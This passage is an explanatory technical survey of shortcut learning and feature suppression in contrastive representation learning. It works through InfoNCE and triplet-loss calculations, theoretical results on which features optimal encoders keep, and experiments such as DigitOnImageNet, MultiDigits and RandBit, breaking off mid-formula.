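# Shortcut learning in contrastive representation learning

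## What does contrastive learning train an encoder to do, and what counts as a shortcut?

Contrastive learning trains a neural network, called an encoder, by comparing items with one another. The encoder turns each input (an image, a sentence, a few seconds of video) into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training pulls the embeddings of matching items together and pushes those of non-matching items apart. Engineers then use the embeddings for tasks such as searching a picture collection, diagnosing a disease from images of blood cells, or estimating how close a robot is to finishing a task. Training requires only a rule for which items match, so an encoder can learn from large unlabelled collections.

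But items can match for reasons unrelated to that purpose. Suppose engineers want an encoder that recognises actions in video, but they have no labels. They treat two short clips from the same video as a match and clips from different videos as non-matches. *Motion-aware Contrastive Video Representation Learning via Foreground-background Merging* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a diving video. The diver stands on the springboard in one clip and takes off in the other, but the background is almost identical and fills more than three quarters of the picture. An encoder can match the clips by encoding the pool and ignoring the diver, and it then recognises the setting instead of the action. *Removing the Background by Adding the Background* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2020) calls this "background cheating" and gives the example of a model that mistakes a person turning a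 cartwheel on a football field for someone playing football.

Contrastive training compares an item, called the anchor, with other items. It treats positives as matching the anchor and negatives as not matching. These assignments can be wrong. For example, a negative may well show the same thing as the anchor.

### Where the pairs come from

Contrastive learning on images usually trains on altered copies of photographs. SimCLR, introduced by Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, takes a batch of N photographs and makes two copies of each, cropping, recolouring and blurring them at random. These changes are called augmentations. The two copies of one photograph are each other's positives, and the remaining 2(N − 1) copies in the batch serve as negatives. Nobody checks whether the negatives show the same kind of thing,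 so two photographs of different beagles count as a non-match. The choice of augmentations also reflects a judgement about what is irrelevant. For example, two crops of one photograph tend to have similar colours, which might be enough to match them, and random recolouring removes that cue.

Labels give the designer more control over the pairs. A face recognition system can use two photographs of one person as the anchor and positive, and a photograph of someone else as the negative. The lighting, clothes and background may then differ between the anchor and positive, unless all the photographs of that person were taken in one session. Captions are used similarly in image-text models such as CLIP, where a picture and its caption form the positive pair and the captions of other pictures are the negatives.

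In video, speech and robot recordings, positives can be chosen by closeness in time. Van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, trained encoders to pick out what comes a little later in a recording from among samples taken elsewhere. They reasoned that noise changes from moment to moment, while interesting properties last longer, such as the phoneme in a stretch of speech, the object in a picture or the story line of a book. They call these properties "slow features". But the wall of a room changes even more slowly, so an encoder can match samples by the wall instead of learning those properties. In Time-Contrastive Networks, an earlier method, several cameras film one scene. Frames from the same instant are positives and frames from other instants are negatives. The wall appears in both, so it doesn't help the encoder tell them apart.

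### The triplet loss and InfoNCE

A loss is the number that training reduces. The triplet loss takes one anchor a, one positive p and one negative n:

L = max(0, d(a,p) − d(a,n) + m)

Here d(a,p) and d(a,n) are the distances from the anchor's embedding to the embeddings of the positive and the negative, and m is the margin, a positive number set by the designer. If the margin is 0.2, the positive is at distance 0.5 and the negative is at 0.6, then the loss is 0.1, and training will move the positive closer or the negative away. If the negative reaches 0.7 while the positive stays at 0.5, the loss is zero and this triplet no longer affects the encoder.

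InfoNCE, which van den Oord and colleagues introduced, sets the positive against many negatives at once. In the form now common, with K negatives n₁, n₂ and so on, the loss for one anchor is:

L = −log ( exp(s(a,p)/τ) / ( exp(s(a,p)/τ) + Σᵢ exp(s(a,nᵢ)/τ) ) )

The function s measures the similarity of two embeddings, usually as cosine similarity, which ranges from −1 for embeddings that point in opposite directions to 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction. Exponentials turn the similarities into positive numbers, and Σᵢ adds them up over the K negatives. The fraction is in effect the probability that the encoder assigns to the positive in a multiple-choice question with K + 1 options. A fraction near 1 gives a loss near zero. If all the options were equally similar to the anchor, the loss would be log(K + 1).

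The remaining symbol, τ, is the temperature, another positive number that the designer sets. Wang and Liu (2020), in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*, derived its role from the gradients, which determine how training changes the encoder. The pull on the positive always equals the total push on the negatives, and the temperature determines how that push is divided among them. Suppose there are two negatives, with similarities of 0.6 and 0.1 to the anchor. The nearer one receives 62 per cent of the push at a temperature of 1 and more than 99 per cent at 0.1. As the temperature approaches zero, InfoNCE becomes a triplet loss with margin 0 on the nearest negative, and at very high temperatures all negatives receive the same push. This matters for shortcuts because the nearest negatives are the ones that the encoder's current features fail to separate from the anchor.

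The 2018 InfoNCE formula had a learned matrix in its similarity score and no temperature. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues used cosine similarity and a temperature, and called their version NT-Xent. *Temperature-Free Loss Function for Contrastive Learning* (2025) notes that recent papers mostly call that version InfoNCE.

Neither formula contains a term for what the items depict. Van den Oord and colleagues proved that lowering InfoNCE raises a lower bound on the mutual information between anchor and positive, that is, how much knowing one reveals about the other. Two clips from one video share information about the diver and the pool, and both count towards the bound.

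### What a linear probe measures

Researchers usually test what an encoder has learned by fitting a linear probe. They freeze the encoder, compute embeddings for a set of labelled inputs, and train a linear classifier to predict the labels from the embeddings alone. They then measure the classifier's accuracy on new inputs. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares probes to thermometers because they measure the network without changing it.

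A linear probe tests whether a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding is enough to tell the classes apart. It can miss information in the embedding that a classifier with an extra layer could recover. A good score does not prove that contrastive training put the feature there, either. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) points out that simple visual features are often decodable from an untrained network. SimCLR adds a complication because its loss applies to the output of the projection head, a small extra network that sits on top of the encoder during training. Engineers then discard the head and use (and probe) the layer beneath it.

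For shortcuts, the most important limit is that a feature can be decodable and still have almost no influence on distances. For example, an embedding might consist of two numbers, the first 0 or 10 depending on the room and the second 0 or 1 depending on the action. A probe for the action gives all its weight to the second number and scores perfectly. But two clips of the same action in different rooms are 10 apart, while clips of two different actions in one room are 1 apart, so a search for the clips most similar to a given clip returns clips from the same room. Real networks show milder versions of this. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes networks that compute an easy and a hard feature equally reliably, yet the easy one accounts for far more of the variation in their internal activity. Comparisons by similarity then mostly follow the easy feature.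 This may not matter to somebody training a classifier on the embeddings, but it matters a great deal to somebody using the distances themselves, for search or to measure a robot's progress.

### Target concepts, context features, shortcuts and suppression

The target concept is what the designer wants the embedding to represent, which in the diving example is the action. A context feature is any other property of the input, such as the pool or the camera. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) makes a similar distinction for robots between task-relevant and task-irrelevant factors. A shortcut is a feature that lowers the training loss but does not serve the intended use. Feature suppression occurs when an encoder drops one informative feature while representing another.

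Context features, shortcuts and suppression are different things, though they are easy to confuse. *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026), for example, treats suppression as the form that shortcut learning takes in contrastive training. The pool is a context feature whatever the encoder does with it, but it is a shortcut only where it helps to pick out positives, which it would not do if every clip in the collection came from the same pool. The embedding of two numbers relies on a shortcut without suppressing any feature. Conversely, an encoder that represents an animal's shape but drops its colour has suppressed a feature, though this may not matter at all to someone who can name the species from its shape.

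Two formal definitions of feature suppression can classify the same encoder differently. In *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) say an encoder suppresses a feature if the embeddings have the same distribution whatever value the feature takes, and distinguishes it if different values land in regions that do not overlap. Most real encoders probably fall between the two. In *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) choose a list of target features and say an encoder exhibits suppression if a linear readout of at least one of them has any error. An encoder that stores the action in a form a linear readout cannot fully recover therefore suppresses it on Wu and colleagues' definition but not on Robinson and colleagues'. Neither definition covers the embedding of two numbers, where the action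 is perfectly readable but the room governs the distances. Wu and colleagues also distinguish suppression from dimensional collapse, in which embeddings occupy only a few of the available dimensions.

Whether a feature is a shortcut depends on what the encoder is used for. In the standard example, described in *ShortcutProbe* (2025), classifiers rely on a water background to identify waterbirds and do worse when the bird stands on land. For an encoder of places, the water is the target concept and the bird is context. *Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition* (2025) treats the scene both as a target and as a nuisance, taking scene labels from a network trained to recognise places and using them to remove scene information from action features. Even for a single use, the distinction can be unclear. Snow is fair evidence of skiing because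 skiing always happens on snow, as Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky (2025) observe in *Seeing Beyond the Scene*, but a baseball field is poor evidence of what a person is doing when that person is standing on it and playing the violin.

The literature has no agreed definition of a shortcut. It does not even have an agreed name: *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists spurious correlations, confounders and Clever Hans behaviour (after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic) as terms for the same phenomenon. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, sort existing definitions into three lines:

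- Distribution shift: a shortcut gives high accuracy on data like the training data and fails when the data change. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) has a precise version, in which a spurious feature adds information about the answer during training and none in deployment.
- Causal structure: a shortcut is a feature whose correlation with the label is not causal.
- Robustness: a shortcut is a brittle feature, one that small adversarial changes to the input can overturn.

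A classifier might recognise diving by the tiles of one particular pool and only ever run at that pool. Under the causal definition, the tiles are a shortcut from the start. Under the distribution definition, they do no harm until the camera moves to another pool. Under the robustness definition, it depends on how easily a small change to the pixels disguises them. Li and colleagues themselves propose judging one feature relative to another. For handwritten digits in red or green, their test would measure how far the classifier separates pairs of images that belong together, first among pairs that differ in colour but not in digit class, then among pairs that differ in digit class but not in colour. Colour is a shortcut relative to digit class if it causes more wrongful separation.

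These definitions mostly presuppose a label for the model to predict, and contrastive training often has none, which is a good reason to define shortcuts for encoders by intended use. Robinson and colleagues list the choice of pairs as a source of bias in contrastive learning, on top of those that supervised learning already has, such as the optimiser and the architecture. Suppose every action in a video collection occurs equally often in every room. The room doesn't help a supervised classifier predict the action, because rooms don't correlate with labels. But it does help a contrastive encoder identify the positive, because two clips of one video share a room and most negatives come from other rooms. If the negatives come from the anchor's own room, the room stops helping. The pairs determine which features can help, but not which of those the encoder learns. Robinson and colleagues also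 proved, under idealised conditions, that encoders with and without a given feature can reach the same minimum of InfoNCE, and Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, built datasets in which several helpful features compete.

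## How can an encoder satisfy the loss without learning the target concept?

Suppose a collection of video clips shows people pouring or stirring, some in a kitchen and some in a workshop, and the target concept is the action. An encoder could output 0 for every kitchen clip and 1 for every workshop clip. Its output would contain no information about the action, but its training loss could still be very low, depending on which clips are compared.

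### Two rooms and two actions

The triplet loss in this example uses squared distances, as in *FaceNet* (2015), a face recognition system. With a margin of 0.2, and with a, p and n now standing for the three embeddings, the loss is:

L = max(0, (a − p)² − (a − n)² + 0.2)

Suppose the anchor is a clip of pouring in the kitchen, so that a = 0. The positive always shows pouring and the negative always shows stirring, but their rooms can vary.

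| Room of positive | Room of negative | (a − p)² | (a − n)² | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | Workshop | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Kitchen | Kitchen | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Workshop | Workshop | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Workshop | Kitchen | 1 | 0 | 1.2 |

When only the negative comes from the other room, the sum inside the brackets is −0.8, so the loss and the gradient are both 0. The loss does not depend on whether the room or the action separates the positive from the negative.

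When all three clips come from the kitchen, the loss is 0.2, the same as for an encoder that gives every clip the same embedding. The gradient is also zero, because a squared distance has zero slope when the two embeddings are equal. A real encoder's embeddings would differ slightly, and training could then amplify any difference that happened to correlate with the action.

The last row is a conflict triplet, in which the negative shares the anchor's context and the positive does not. The loss is 1.2, and the gradient pulls the anchor and the positive together even though they come from different rooms. Conflict triplets therefore penalize the room encoder, but they may be rare. If they make up 1 per cent of the triplets, and in the other 99 per cent only the negative comes from the other room, the mean loss is 0.01 × 1.2 = 0.012. An encoder with a constant output would have a mean loss of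 0.2, so encoding the room removes 94 per cent of that loss.

An encoder that output 0 for pouring and 1 for stirring would have no loss on these triplets. The room encoder's mean loss is only 0.012 higher, and it can close most of that gap without learning anything about the action. If its output for the workshop changes from 1 to about 0.45, the squared distance between the rooms falls to 0.2. The easy triplets still have no loss, the conflict triplets have a loss of 0.4 each, and the mean falls to 0.004. Some separation between the rooms gives a lower loss than none until conflict triplets make up half of the total. In training, more than a third of random batches of 100 triplets would contain no conflict triplets, and those batches would leave the room encoder unchanged.

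*FaceNet* aimed to make the distance between all faces of one person small, whatever the imaging conditions. The loss can enforce this only through triplets in which the conditions vary, and identity labels make such triplets possible. Suppose instead that each positive comes from the same video as its anchor, and each video stays in one room. The positive then always shares the anchor's room, so there are no conflict triplets, and an encoder that represents only the room has a loss only when the negative also comes from that room. If there are 100 equally common rooms and the encoder places them well apart, this happens for one random negative in 100, and the mean loss is 0.002 with *FaceNet*'s margin of 0.2.

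### Finding the positive among a thousand negatives

InfoNCE uses many negatives, so a feature with only two values cannot identify the positive. But context usually has many more values, because it combines the room, the camera and the lighting. Suppose that context has 2ⁿ equally common values (n bits), that the positive always shares the anchor's context, and that the negatives are drawn at random.

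An idealised encoder that represents only this context gives the same embedding to all items with the same context. It places different contexts so far apart that negatives from other contexts add almost nothing to the InfoNCE denominator. If M negatives share the anchor's context, the positive is one of 1 + M items with identical embeddings. Its share of the denominator is 1/(1 + M), so the loss is log(1 + M).

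With 1,023 negatives and 10 bits of context, each negative has a 1 in 1,024 chance of sharing the anchor's context, so M, the number that do, averages about 1. For 37 per cent of anchors, M is zero and so is the loss. For another 37 per cent, M is 1 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69 nats (the unit of information when logarithms are natural). The average loss is about 0.57 nats, compared with log 1,024, or 6.93 nats, for guessing at random among the 1,024 options.

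An encoder that represents only the action, which is what the designer wants, does barely better than guessing on this loss, while the useless encoder does very well. If half of the clips show pouring and half show stirring, the action carries one bit of information. Because the negatives are random, about half of them show the same action as the anchor, and the action encoder's average loss is 6.24 nats. In the triplet example, its loss was zero because labels ensured that every negative showed the other action.

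The table gives the average loss of the idealised encoder for other amounts of context, always with 1,023 negatives.

| Bits encoded | Average number of negatives that match | Average loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,023 | 6.93 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.48 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.57 |
| 11 | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| 15 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

These figures assume a low temperature. Suppose embeddings of different contexts are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is 0. At a temperature of 0.1, the negatives from other contexts add only about 0.05 nats to the loss of an anchor with no matching negative. At 0.5, they would raise the loss to 4.9 nats, but an encoder that separated items perfectly by any other feature would have the same loss if its embeddings were arranged the same way.

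Even a more powerful encoder cannot get below log(1 + M) if the positive and the anchor share only the context, though it could if they also share something else, such as the action. *A Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Unsupervised Representation Learning* (Arora, Khandeparkar and colleagues, 2019) proves this limit for a model in which the anchor and the positive are drawn independently from the same "latent class" and the negatives are drawn from the whole collection. Some negatives then come from the anchor's class, which the paper calls class collision. However powerful the encoder, these negatives keep the average loss from falling below the average of log(1 + M). The paper's example of a latent class is "dog", but the mathematics does not require a class to be meaningful, so a class could equally be a room. The paper also proves that a low contrastive loss leads to good linear classification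 of the latent classes, which means good classification of rooms if the latent classes are rooms.

In the same model, Awasthi, Dikkala and Kamath (2022) proved in *Do More Negative Samples Necessarily Hurt in Contrastive Learning?* that when latent classes do not overlap, the encoder with the lowest loss maps every item in a class to the same vector. The proof starts with an arbitrary encoder and replaces the embeddings of all clips from a room with the embedding of one clip chosen at random from that room. Averaged over the choice of clip, this does not raise the loss, and it lowers the InfoNCE loss unless the clips already had the same embedding. If engineers pair clips at random from within each room, the optimal encoder therefore completely erases the difference between pouring and stirring. This depends on the positive having nothing in common with the anchor except the room. Two clips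 from one video usually share the action too, and Awasthi and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions do not match practical uses of contrastive learning.

Researchers usually treat class collision as a problem. Arora and colleagues suspected that too many negatives could harm an encoder because more of them would come from the anchor's class, but Awasthi and colleagues showed that this harm does not occur with perfect optimisation and equally common classes. Collisions in context, however, help to prevent shortcuts, because negatives from the anchor's own room are the only ones that a room encoder cannot distinguish from the positive. *Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets* (2026) also covers a version in which all negatives come from other classes. If the class is the room, M is always 0 in this version and the room encoder has almost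 no loss. Engineers can create this situation by accident, for instance by taking negatives only from other recordings when each recording was made in a different room.

### Saturation

The first few bits an encoder represents each lower the loss by about 0.69 nats. Going from 10 bits to 11 lowers it by 0.26, and going from 15 to 16 lowers it by only 0.01. By then the loss has saturated, meaning it is so close to zero that more information can hardly lower it.

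The calculation treats all bits alike, whether they describe the room or the action, so encoding the action lowers the loss less when the encoder already represents more context. The one bit that separates pouring from stirring lowers the loss by 0.69 nats if the encoder represents nothing else, by 0.26 if it already represents 10 bits of context, and by 0.01 if it already represents 15.

Larger batches help, but slowly. The average number of negatives that share the anchor's context is the number of negatives divided by 2ⁿ, so one more bit of context calls for about twice as many negatives to keep that number the same. Chen, Luo and Li tested saturation directly with artificial images that contained k random bits and nothing else. They left out the part of the loss that pulls positives together and trained only with the part that spreads embeddings out. This part stopped improving after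 a few bits, somewhat later with larger batches, and they concluded that 30 bits would require a batch of more than a billion. (They also added such bits to ordinary images, to see whether encoders still learned what the images showed.)

SimCLR with a batch of 4,096 photographs has 8,190 negatives per anchor. If the context had 13 bits, or 8,192 equally common values, about one negative would match the anchor. The background of a photograph probably contains much more information than that. Twenty bits are enough to give each of a million photographs its own number, and an encoder that outputs these numbers solves the training task completely.

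InfoNCE's bound on mutual information also saturates. Chen, Gan and colleagues (2021) point out in *Simpler, Faster, Stronger* that the estimate can never exceed the logarithm of the number of options, even if the anchor and the positive share far more information. As the estimate approaches that limit, the positive receives nearly all the weight in the denominator and the gradient vanishes. In low-precision arithmetic, rounding errors can then swamp the remaining signal. Their alternative, FlatNCE, takes the positive out of the denominator so that the loss keeps pushing the negatives away. *Contrastive Mutual Information Learning* (2025) averages over the negatives instead of summing them, which makes the loss less sensitive to batch size. Neither change ensures that the encoder uses the extra signal to learn the action rather than finer details of the kitchen.

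### Optimal encoders with and without a given feature

So far the context had an advantage because it had more values than the action. Robinson and colleagues showed that an encoder can drop a feature without increasing the loss even when all features are equally informative. In their model, each input has several independent features. An encoder suppresses a feature if the embeddings have the same distribution whatever the feature's value, and distinguishes it if the embeddings for different values never overlap. They proved (Proposition 1) that for any feature, an encoder of either kind can reach the lowest possible InfoNCE loss as the number of negatives goes to infinity.

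The proof uses the fact that with unlimited negatives, and apart from constants, InfoNCE splits into two terms:

L = (1/2τ) · E‖f(x) − f(x⁺)‖² + E log E exp(f(x⁺)·f(x⁻)/τ)

Here f is the encoder, x and x⁺ are the anchor and the positive, x⁻ is a random negative, and E is an average. The alignment term, on the left, is zero when each anchor and its positive have identical embeddings. The uniformity term is lowest when embeddings spread evenly over the sphere, as Wang and Isola showed earlier.

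An encoder can output a single feature, k, and ignore everything else. The two copies of an image come from the same original, so they have the same value of k and the alignment term is zero. The proposition also assumes that every feature is spread evenly over a sphere of the same dimension as the embedding, so the outputs are evenly spread and the uniformity term is at its minimum. The same argument works for any choice of k. An encoder that outputs feature j distinguishes j, and one that outputs any other feature suppresses j, because the features are independent.

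Two single-feature encoders produce embeddings with exactly the same distribution, so their losses are equal for any number of negatives. The limit of unlimited negatives is needed only to show that no other encoder achieves a lower loss.

The assumption of even spread is much more restrictive, because it requires every feature to have infinitely many values and be able to fill the sphere alone. An encoder that only distinguishes pouring from stirring can reach just two points on the sphere, so its loss is higher than that of an encoder with a richer feature. The two encoders in the proposition then no longer tie exactly, and the one that represents the context usually has the lower loss. An encoder that represents both the context and the action may have a lower loss than either, which the proposition rules out by assuming that one feature is enough.

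The room and the action are also not independent if people mostly stir in the kitchen. An encoder that represents only the room then contains some information about the action, so it does not strictly suppress the action. It is still of little use for recognising stirring in a workshop.

Another unrealistic assumption in the model is that an augmented copy of one image never equals an augmented copy of another. An unrestricted encoder can then identify which original a copy came from and output the original's colour, even after random recolouring. No real network could do this reliably. The proposition is only about the loss, so it doesn't establish which optimal encoder training will find.

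Robinson and colleagues also looked for signs of the problem in 33 encoders, which they trained with different settings on images that varied in colour, shape and texture. Encoders with a lower InfoNCE loss tended to make fewer errors on colour but more on shape and texture. Among seven encoders trained on photographs with digits pasted onto them, a lower loss went with better recognition of the digits and worse recognition of the objects. These are correlations across training settings, and the settings may have affected both the loss and the features. Still, they are a good reason not to choose an encoder by its training loss.

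### What the two views share

*Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) proves that, under certain conditions, training recovers everything that the two views of an item (the two versions that form a positive pair) always share. The paper calls these shared properties "content" and the properties that may differ between views "style". This theorem seems at first to contradict Robinson and colleagues.

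Their Theorem 4.4 concerns an encoder g that minimises:

E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x))

where x and x̃ are the two views and H is entropy, a measure of how widely the embeddings spread. InfoNCE approaches this kind of objective as the number of negatives grows. The theorem says that the resulting embedding is an invertible function of the content, so it contains all the information about the content and none about style beyond what the content itself implies.

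The reasoning is similar to the proof above. An encoder that depends only on content gives both views the same embedding, so the first term of the loss is zero. It can also spread its outputs evenly over the space, which maximises their entropy. Any other optimal encoder must do both. If it depended on style, some changes of style would change the embedding, and the first term would no longer be zero. If it lost part of the content, it could not fill the space.

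The theorem needs several conditions:

- The underlying properties vary continuously, and a smooth, invertible process turns them into images.
- Every style property has some chance of changing between views.
- The embedding has exactly as many dimensions as the content.
- Training uses unlimited data and reaches the global minimum.

Content and style may depend on each other, which earlier results of this kind had mostly excluded.

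The condition on dimensions resolves the apparent contradiction. In the model of Robinson and colleagues, each feature alone is large enough to fill the embedding, so an optimal encoder has to leave something out, and the loss does not determine what. In the theorem, the embedding has exactly enough space for all the content, so leaving any out would waste space. When von Kügelgen and colleagues gave an encoder too few dimensions in a simulation, it learned a mixture of some of the content, and with too many it also encoded style. Nobody knows how many independent properties two crops of a photograph share, so it is hard to say which case is closer to real images. Chen, Luo and Li used outputs of 128 numbers for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and reported that larger outputs had little effect, which suggests that lack of space is not the main limit in practice.

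Either way, the target concept has no special status in the theorem. Content is whatever both views share, so if two clips show pouring in the same kitchen, both the kitchen and the pouring are content. Von Kügelgen and colleagues say that the choice of augmentation implicitly decides what counts as content, and urge care in medical imaging. In the diving video, the pool is content because it appears in both clips, while the diver's pose is style because it changes. An encoder that met the conditions of the theorem would keep the pool and discard the pose.

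Even when the target concept is content, the guarantee is limited because an invertible function may mix the action with the room in a way that a linear probe cannot undo. The function may also give the room far more influence than the action on distances between embeddings, as in the earlier embedding of two numbers.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues showed experimentally that practice can depart far from the theorem. They rendered images of seven kinds of object while controlling properties such as position, lighting and background colour. Then they trained encoders with InfoNCE and tested which properties they could predict from the embeddings. With small random crops as the only augmentation, they could predict background hue perfectly, with a score of 1.00. The score for object class was 0.14, about what guessing among seven classes would give. When they added random colour changes, the score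 for background hue fell to 0.02 and the score for class rose to 1.00.

Cropping an image does not change the class of the object in it, so by the theorem, class information should survive in both cases. Von Kügelgen and colleagues attribute the failure to shortcuts and list several ways their conditions did not hold. For example, class is not continuous, and real augmentations change several properties at once. Small crops may also miss the object, so that the two views share the background but not the object.

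They also made views by changing an object's position and rendering the scene again, which comes closer to meeting the theorem's assumptions. With these views, class scored 1.00 and background hue 0.97, so the encoder kept the background along with the object, much as the theorem predicts.

### When a context feature can serve as a shortcut

A context feature can lower the loss only if the positive shares it with the anchor more often than a random negative does, but they don't have to share it every time. Suppose the context is one of two equally common rooms. The anchor's room provides 1 bit of information about the positive's room if the two always match, 0.92 bits if they match in 99 per cent of pairs, and 0.53 bits if they match in 90 per cent. At 50 per cent it provides none, because a random negative matches just as often. The room also doesn't help if every negative comes from the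 anchor's room, and Robinson and colleagues proved in their model that an optimal encoder then suppresses this feature.

An encoder can lower the loss with a shortcut feature and still benefit from learning the target concept. Distinguishing two rooms lowers a loss of 6.93 nats by at most 0.69, so the encoder can lower it much further by also learning the action. Context alone can bring the loss close to zero only if it has many possible values relative to the number of negatives. Several features can provide enough values in combination, even if each has relatively few. If the room, the camera and the time of day were independent and had 32 equally common values each, they would provide 15 bits together, and the loss with 1,023 negatives would be about 0.02 nats.

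The encoder must also be able to compute the feature from its training inputs. In the experiment with rendered objects, random recolouring made the background hue useless, but recolouring would not hide the shape of a kitchen counter. If the counter and the action both remain visible, and either would help to identify the positive, the outcome depends on which the network learns first.

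## Why do encoders learn easy features and drop harder ones?

Very different encoders can reach the same low loss, so the loss alone does not determine which one training produces. A network starts from random weights and changes them in small steps, and it tends to learn simple features first. Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias and first studied it in supervised networks. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment by Shah and colleagues, in which each image combined a handwritten digit with a small photograph. Images in one class always paired a 0 with a car, and images in the other always paired a 1 with a truck. Either half was enough to predict the class, but every network relied on the digit alone, and replacing the photograph did not change the predictions. Larger networks, regularisation, adversarial training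 and ensembles did not fix this.

The 2026 work partly revises this result. It treats a network's top-ranked spectral components as its most important features, and by this measure some networks do use the photograph.

### Stamped digits, small digits and random bits

In 2021, Chen, Luo and Li published the first systematic tests of this kind on contrastive learning. They built three datasets in which an easy feature and a harder one both help identify the positive.

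In DigitOnImageNet, each ImageNet photograph has a handwritten digit stamped on it in nine fixed places before cropping. The digit cannot help to find the positive if every photograph carries the same digit image, but it provides 10 bits of information if there are 1,024 equally common ones. As the number of different digit images rose, SimCLR's embeddings became better for recognising digits and much worse for recognising the objects in the photographs. Batch size and the depth of the projection head had almost no effect on this trade-off.

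A supervised network trained on the same images with object labels was about equally accurate however many digits there were, so the digits do not hide the objects. This comparison doesn't show that supervised training avoids easy features in general, because the stamped digits don't help predict the object labels. In the experiment with cars and trucks, the digit did predict the label, and supervised networks ignored the photograph.

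MultiDigits is a little closer to a natural scene. Each image contains two handwritten digits at random positions on a 112 by 112 pixel canvas. One digit is always 20 pixels wide, and the other ranges from 20 to 80. The table gives the percentage accuracy of a linear probe on the small digit.

| Width of the other digit | Supervised | SimCLR, temperature 0.05 | SimCLR, temperature 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
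| 20 | 99.1 | 97.8 | 98.7 |
| 30 | 99.2 | 97.6 | 98.8 |
| 40 | 99.2 | 96.2 | 98.3 |
| 50 | 99.2 | 96.5 | 87.5 |
| 60 | 99.1 | 88.5 | 24.9 |
| 70 | 99.1 | 74.5 | 19.8 |
| 80 | 99.0 | 39.9 | 20.3 |

An untrained network scores about 17 per cent, so at a temperature of 0.2 the trained encoder encodes almost nothing about the small digit. Accuracy on the large digit stays above 97 per cent throughout. Random crops miss a small digit more often than a large one, which makes it a less reliable cue, but this can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy on the small digit was 98 per cent with the same crops when the other digit was 40 pixels wide. The number of objects isn't the problem either, since probe accuracy stayed at about 99 per cent when Chen and colleagues placed up to eight digits of equal size on the canvas.

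RandBit gives exact control over how much information the easy feature carries. Chen and colleagues drew a random integer for each image, wrote it in binary, and added one channel per bit to the red, green and blue channels. Each added channel has the same value at every pixel, and the augmentations do not change these channels, so both copies of an image have identical bits. A few bits were enough to make probe accuracy on handwritten digits collapse. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, fewer than 15 bits were enough to make encoders ignore the photographs completely. ImageNet gave similar results. Changing the contrastive loss or the batch size did not prevent the collapse, nor did keeping a memory of negatives from earlier batches. Lowering the temperature helped slightly, but it made the embeddings worse when no bits were added.

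Saturation partly explains this, because an encoder that has learned the bits can barely reduce its loss any further. But it doesn't explain why the encoder learns the bits before it learns what is in the photograph.

A variational autoencoder of the same size, which learns by compressing an image and reconstructing it, suffered much less from the added bits. It has to reproduce the picture, and random bits don't help with that. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Flow Encoders*, found a similar contrast between SimCLR and a masked autoencoder when they added a watermark to each photograph. But generative models have a simplicity bias too. *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) shows that diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise, learn simple statistics of the data before complex ones. The difference from contrastive encoders is probably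 that their loss stays high until they have learned the complex ones too.

### What makes a feature easy

Robinson and colleagues used datasets of the same kind in 2021 when they found that a lower loss correlated with better readout of colour or digits and worse readout of harder features. In Trifeature, each image shows one of ten shapes in one of ten colours with one of ten textures, and there are 100 images of each combination. Robinson and colleagues switched off the colour changes in SimCLR's augmentations, so colour remained a usable cue. In STL-digits, each image is a photograph overlaid with a three-by-three grid of copies of a handwritten digit.

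The encoders differed in temperature and in how strongly training focused on hard negatives, two settings that affect which features an encoder represents. Robinson and colleagues then computed every loss at a temperature of 0.5. This makes the losses comparable, but it also favors encoders trained near that temperature, which may explain some of the correlation.

Each of Trifeature's three features has ten equally common values, so an ideal encoder that represented only shape would have the same loss as one that represented only colour. The loss therefore cannot explain why training settles on colour. Once the encoder has learned colour, learning the other two features lowers the loss only a little more. With the 1,022 negatives that Robinson and colleagues used and a temperature of 0.5, representing one feature lowers an ideal encoder's loss from 6.93 to about 5.3 nats, and representing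 all three lowers it only to about 4.9.

Encoders seem to favour colour because it is available from the start. Robinson and colleagues note that a linear probe can already read it well from an encoder with random weights. The large digit in MultiDigits is also available before training, though to a lesser degree. A probe on an untrained network recognises a digit 80 pixels wide 29 per cent of the time, against 17 per cent for the small one. Early in training, the gradient strengthens whatever already helps to separate positives from negatives, which gives an advantage to features that a probe can read before training.

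Li and colleagues (2026) proved, in their game-theoretic model, that early in training the network learns features with higher explained variance, which gives shortcuts an initial advantage. In the model, an example influences the network more when its features agree with the batch's average gradient, so features that many examples share can reinforce themselves. *Whence the Voice?* (2026) describes a similar process in networks that learn which part of a video frame a sound comes from. If two sources are audible, the one whose sound and image are more similar at the start soon receives nearly all the gradient. The effect is stronger there than in ordinary contrastive learning because the network selects regions with a mask.

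### Why small weights favour strong features

Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, worked out mathematically which features survive in a simplified setting. Their example is a collection of pictures of cats and dogs, some fluffy and some not, against various backgrounds. With the averages of all features set to zero, an image is a vector:

x = yφ₁v₁ + sφ₂v₂ + ρφₖvₖ + noise

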